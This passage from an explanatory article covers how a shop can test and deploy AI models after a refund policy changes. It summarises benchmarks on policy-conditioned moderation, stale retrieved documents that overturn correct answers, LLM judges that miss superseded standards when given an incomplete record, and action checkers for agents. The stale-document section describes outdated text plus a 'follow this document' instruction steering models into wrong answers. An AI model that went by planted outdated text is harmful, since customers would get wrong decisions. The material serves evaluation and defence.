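Three models that would cause the shop quite different problems all score about 90%. With 980 uninformative items instead of 80, each would score about 99%. The shop should therefore leave these items out of the calculation and report two rates:

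old-rule error rate = March purchases wrongly accepted / March purchases tested on days 15 to 30

new-rule error rate = February purchases wrongly refused / February purchases tested on days 15 to 30

The uninformative items can still reveal ordinary mistakes. For example, a model that refuses a return on day 5 has a problem unrelated to the revision.

Ten items of each kind are too few to show that a model is reliable. If a model fails with probability *p* on each item, and the items are independent, the chance of no failures in 100 items is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. For a true failure rate of 3%, that is just under 5%. A perfect result on 100 items therefore shows, at the usual 95% confidence level, only that the true rate is no more than about 3%. A shop that handles 10,000 such returns a month could still get 300 of them wrong. For a perfect result on 10 items, the upper limit is 26%, and lowering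 it to 1% takes about 300 items. These item counts apply to each type of error separately, and asking the same question 100 times doesn't count as 100 items.

Testing the same input under different policies makes it easier to see whether a model responds to the policy at all. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents each image with several moderation policies, some that permit it and some that forbid it. For example, a medical policy might allow nudity in an educational diagram, while a family policy forbids it everywhere. The paired score counts a success only when the model is right under both policies in a pair.

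| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Paired score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 45.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 18.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 1.6 |

Llama Guard 4, a moderation model from Meta, was right about half the time but almost never on both sides of a pair, so it mostly gave the same answer whatever the policy. Song and colleagues then trained a small model on matched pairs, with a penalty for failing to separate the two policies, and it reached a paired score of 72.1. Reasoning helped less. It raised one Qwen model's paired score from 18.6 to 29.8, but each answer took 13 seconds instead of about an eighth of a second.

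Each prompt in this benchmark contains seven alternative policies rather than earlier and later versions of one policy, so the shop's task should be easier. The shop can copy the design by testing each return twice, changing only the purchase date. It would still need the two error rates, because a failed pair doesn't by itself show which window the model favored.

A company can use its existing test set to find items whose correct labels differ under the old and new policies. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes how experts relabel the same content under the new policy and compare the two sets of labels. Pinterest then scores human reviewers and model prompts against the new labels. Only the items whose labels changed can show that a reviewer or model is still applying the old policy. To detect the opposite error, applying the new policy where the old one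 still governs, a company would have to add cases such as appeals against decisions made under the old policy.

### An outdated policy among the retrieved documents

The shop's document store may still contain last year's help page with the 30-day window. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measured how often a page like this turns a right answer into a wrong one. The researchers collected 317 reversals from dated official sources, 70 of them changes to online platforms' policies. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly without documents, then asked those again with an outdated document in the prompt. The table gives the range across four open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families.

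| Subject | Reversals | Correct answers overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 87 | 66–91% |
| Law | 100 | 20–62% |
| Platform policy | 70 | 41–54% |
| Software | 60 | 17–35% |

The prompt behind these rates labeled the outdated text "most current" and told the model to follow it over prior knowledge, so a model that gave the old answer was following instructions. With a neutral heading and no such instruction, the outdated text still overturned 30% of the small Llama model's correct medical answers and 37% of the small Qwen model's. Adding only the instruction to follow the document raised these rates to 66% and 75%. Developers often include such an instruction to stop a model from inventing answers, but it makes an outdated document much more damaging.

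When Ahmed and colleagues gave the models up-to-date medical text instead, none of the correct answers became wrong, and the models corrected 97% to 100% of their earlier mistakes. Greater knowledge didn't protect a model from outdated documents. GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly on its own, but it got 74 of those wrong when given the outdated documents.

The most useful experiment for someone writing a policy page tested whether models take dates into account. The researchers asked about each of 50 reversals twice, first as of a date when the old text still applied and then as of a date when it no longer did, and kept the rest of the prompt the same. The table shows how many times the two larger models correctly switched from the old answer to the new one.

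| What the prompt contained | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Dates only | 6 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| A sentence stating when the old text stopped applying | 50 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| The same information in a small table | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

When the prompt gave only dates, the model had to know when the recommendation had changed, which it may never have learned. When the prompt stated the end date, the model only had to compare two dates. The low scores in the first row are therefore partly due to missing information, not just bad reasoning, but a deployed model will often lack the same information. If a help page is marked "Updated 3 May 2025", the model has to guess whether it still applies, but it doesn't have to guess if the page says "Applies only to purchases made before 1 March 2026".

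Stating the end date helped the smaller models less. Between the earlier and later dates, the share of old answers fell by at most 42 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and at most 30 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A shop that uses a small model to save money would do better to have software choose the text.

Asking a model whether a document is out of date is also unreliable. Llama called all 87 of the outdated medical texts superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Models sometimes identified a text as superseded or uncertain and still followed it, much as models in the chess experiments refuted a move and then played it.

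### Model judges that check for replaced documents

A company can have a second model, a *judge*, check answers before customers see them, and might give the judge a record of which documents have replaced which. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested what happens when that record has gaps. They used 48 pairs of technical standards for the internet in which one had replaced the other.

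For each pair, the judge reviewed an answer that cited the replaced standard. It also reviewed three kinds of correct answer:

- an answer that cited the new standard
- an answer that cited the old standard for a date before the replacement
- a *decoy*, an answer that cited an older standard which a newer one had updated but not replaced

The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards, but no sentence saying that one had replaced the other. A catch counted only if the judge gave the replacement as the reason.

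When the record was correct, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faulty answers. A lookup in the record would catch all of them. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, which left 24 replaced standards listed as still in force. The table shows how many of the faulty answers citing these 24 standards each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | Record reads "in force" | Record reads "no replacement recorded" | Same record, presented as an unverified note | Same record, with a warning that it is incomplete |
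|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did better with no record than with an incomplete one. The judges made no comment on most of the answers they missed. The reply format was part of the reason for this with Gemini, which reported a conflict between the record and the texts on 14 of the 24 once the format offered that option. The other judges rarely or never used that option. Performance also dropped when the record line was literally true because no replacement had been recorded.

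When warned about gaps in the record, three of the judges again caught most of the cases they had started to miss, but their false alarms also returned. With no record, GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8 of the 48 decoys. It objected to none with the incomplete record, and to 8 again with the warning. Shah and colleagues reasonably take this to mean that the judges went back to relying on the texts instead of weighing them against the record.

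In the test without a record, every decoy that a judge flagged had nearly the same title as the newer standard. This would be a problem for the shop, whose 2025 "Refund policy" has the same title as its replacement and perhaps as a later note on gift cards that replaces nothing. The four judges are no longer the newest models, and the test covers only replacements of whole documents, so the exact counts matter less than the effect of the incomplete record.

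Separating the two checks may work better. Software would look up each cited document in the record, and the judge would read the documents without seeing the record. On these 48 pairs, the lookup would catch the 24 replacements still in the record, and GPT-5.5 would catch 23 of the other 24, for a total of 47. A person would have to clear GPT-5.5's false alarms on the decoys.

### Putting the new policy into effect

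The simplest remedy is to give the model the full text of the new policy. If it gets only a notice that "the refund window is now 14 days", it has to combine the change with an older policy, and corrections placed beside outdated text often failed in earlier experiments. However, including the full text makes the prompt longer. Wang and colleagues estimate that policies for commercial assistants run from about 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, whereas a typical question has 50 to 200. They shortened the prompt by up to 93.9% by training a policy into the weights, but overriding that policy in the prompt makes the prompt long again.

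The new text also has to express what the company wants. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) studied customer-service agents whose written policy differed from the intended one. One airline policy offered compensation for a delay only if the customer also wanted to change or cancel the flight, although the airline meant to compensate anyone who was delayed. Agents with existing kinds of memory almost always failed on these cases, because they treated the written policy as correct and learned from whatever had worked under it. Agents that used testers' corrections to revise their memory closed up to 82% of the gap to the best achievable result.

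Memory could also cause the shop's agent to apply the old rule by mistake. An agent that has stored its successful refunds from February may grant similar ones in March, so the shop should delete these memories or attach the purchase dates to them.

The policy should include effective dates: "Purchases made before 1 March 2026 can be returned within 30 days. Purchases made on or after that date can be returned within 14 days." The model also needs the purchase date and today's date. The airline policy reprinted in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025), for example, begins with the current time. The shop could also have its order system calculate the deadline, so that the model only has to report that a purchase of 10 March could be returned until 24 March. This wouldn't work for a moderation rule, where the decision depends on judgment.

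The shop should remove the old policy from its document store once no purchase can be returned under it. The last purchases with a 30-day window are those made on 28 February, which customers can return until 30 March. If the shop deletes the old text on 1 March, the model may apply the new policy to these earlier purchases for the rest of the month. Until the old policy is removed, labeling it with its end date should work for a capable model. Ranking search results by date is a weaker substitute. Ahmed and colleagues found that this reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate, and by little when they were missing. Wrong dates could favor the outdated text. Preferring the newest document would also give the wrong policy to a customer who bought in February.

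A version filter avoids that problem by selecting the text in force on the purchase date, and it greatly improved accuracy on German and French statutes. The filter requires every version of the policy and a reliable purchase date, which the shop's order record supplies.

Retraining makes most sense for a policy that rarely changes and applies to every conversation, such as a developer's conduct document, or for a classifier that must handle huge volumes cheaply. It requires another round of testing and new examples, including dated cases from before and after the revision. Editing the weights directly has often taught models to recite a rule without applying it. Until the new model is ready, developers can put the revised text in the prompt.

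For agents that can issue refunds or change bookings, a second model can check each action against the policy before it takes effect. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes airline agents that mishandled both requests they should have refused and requests they should have carried out. A checker that used the same model as the agent raised the share of tasks completed correctly in all four attempts by 12 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The checker adds a model call to every such action, and it would enforce the old policy if that policy were still in its prompt.

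Human review is the most expensive safeguard, so it should go to cases where the policy versions lead to different decisions. For the shop, these are returns between days 15 and 30, which its software can pick out. Reviewers also make mistakes, and those on Song and colleagues' benchmark got 88% to 90% of the images right. Like the model, reviewers need the new text and the purchase date.

The shop also needs to check for the two errors over different periods. It can stop checking refused refunds for February purchases soon after 30 March, when the last 30-day window closes. Old-rule errors can continue for as long as the model's weights, documents or memory contain the 30-day rule. Since customers won't report these errors, the shop has to keep sampling the refunds it pays more than 14 days after purchase.
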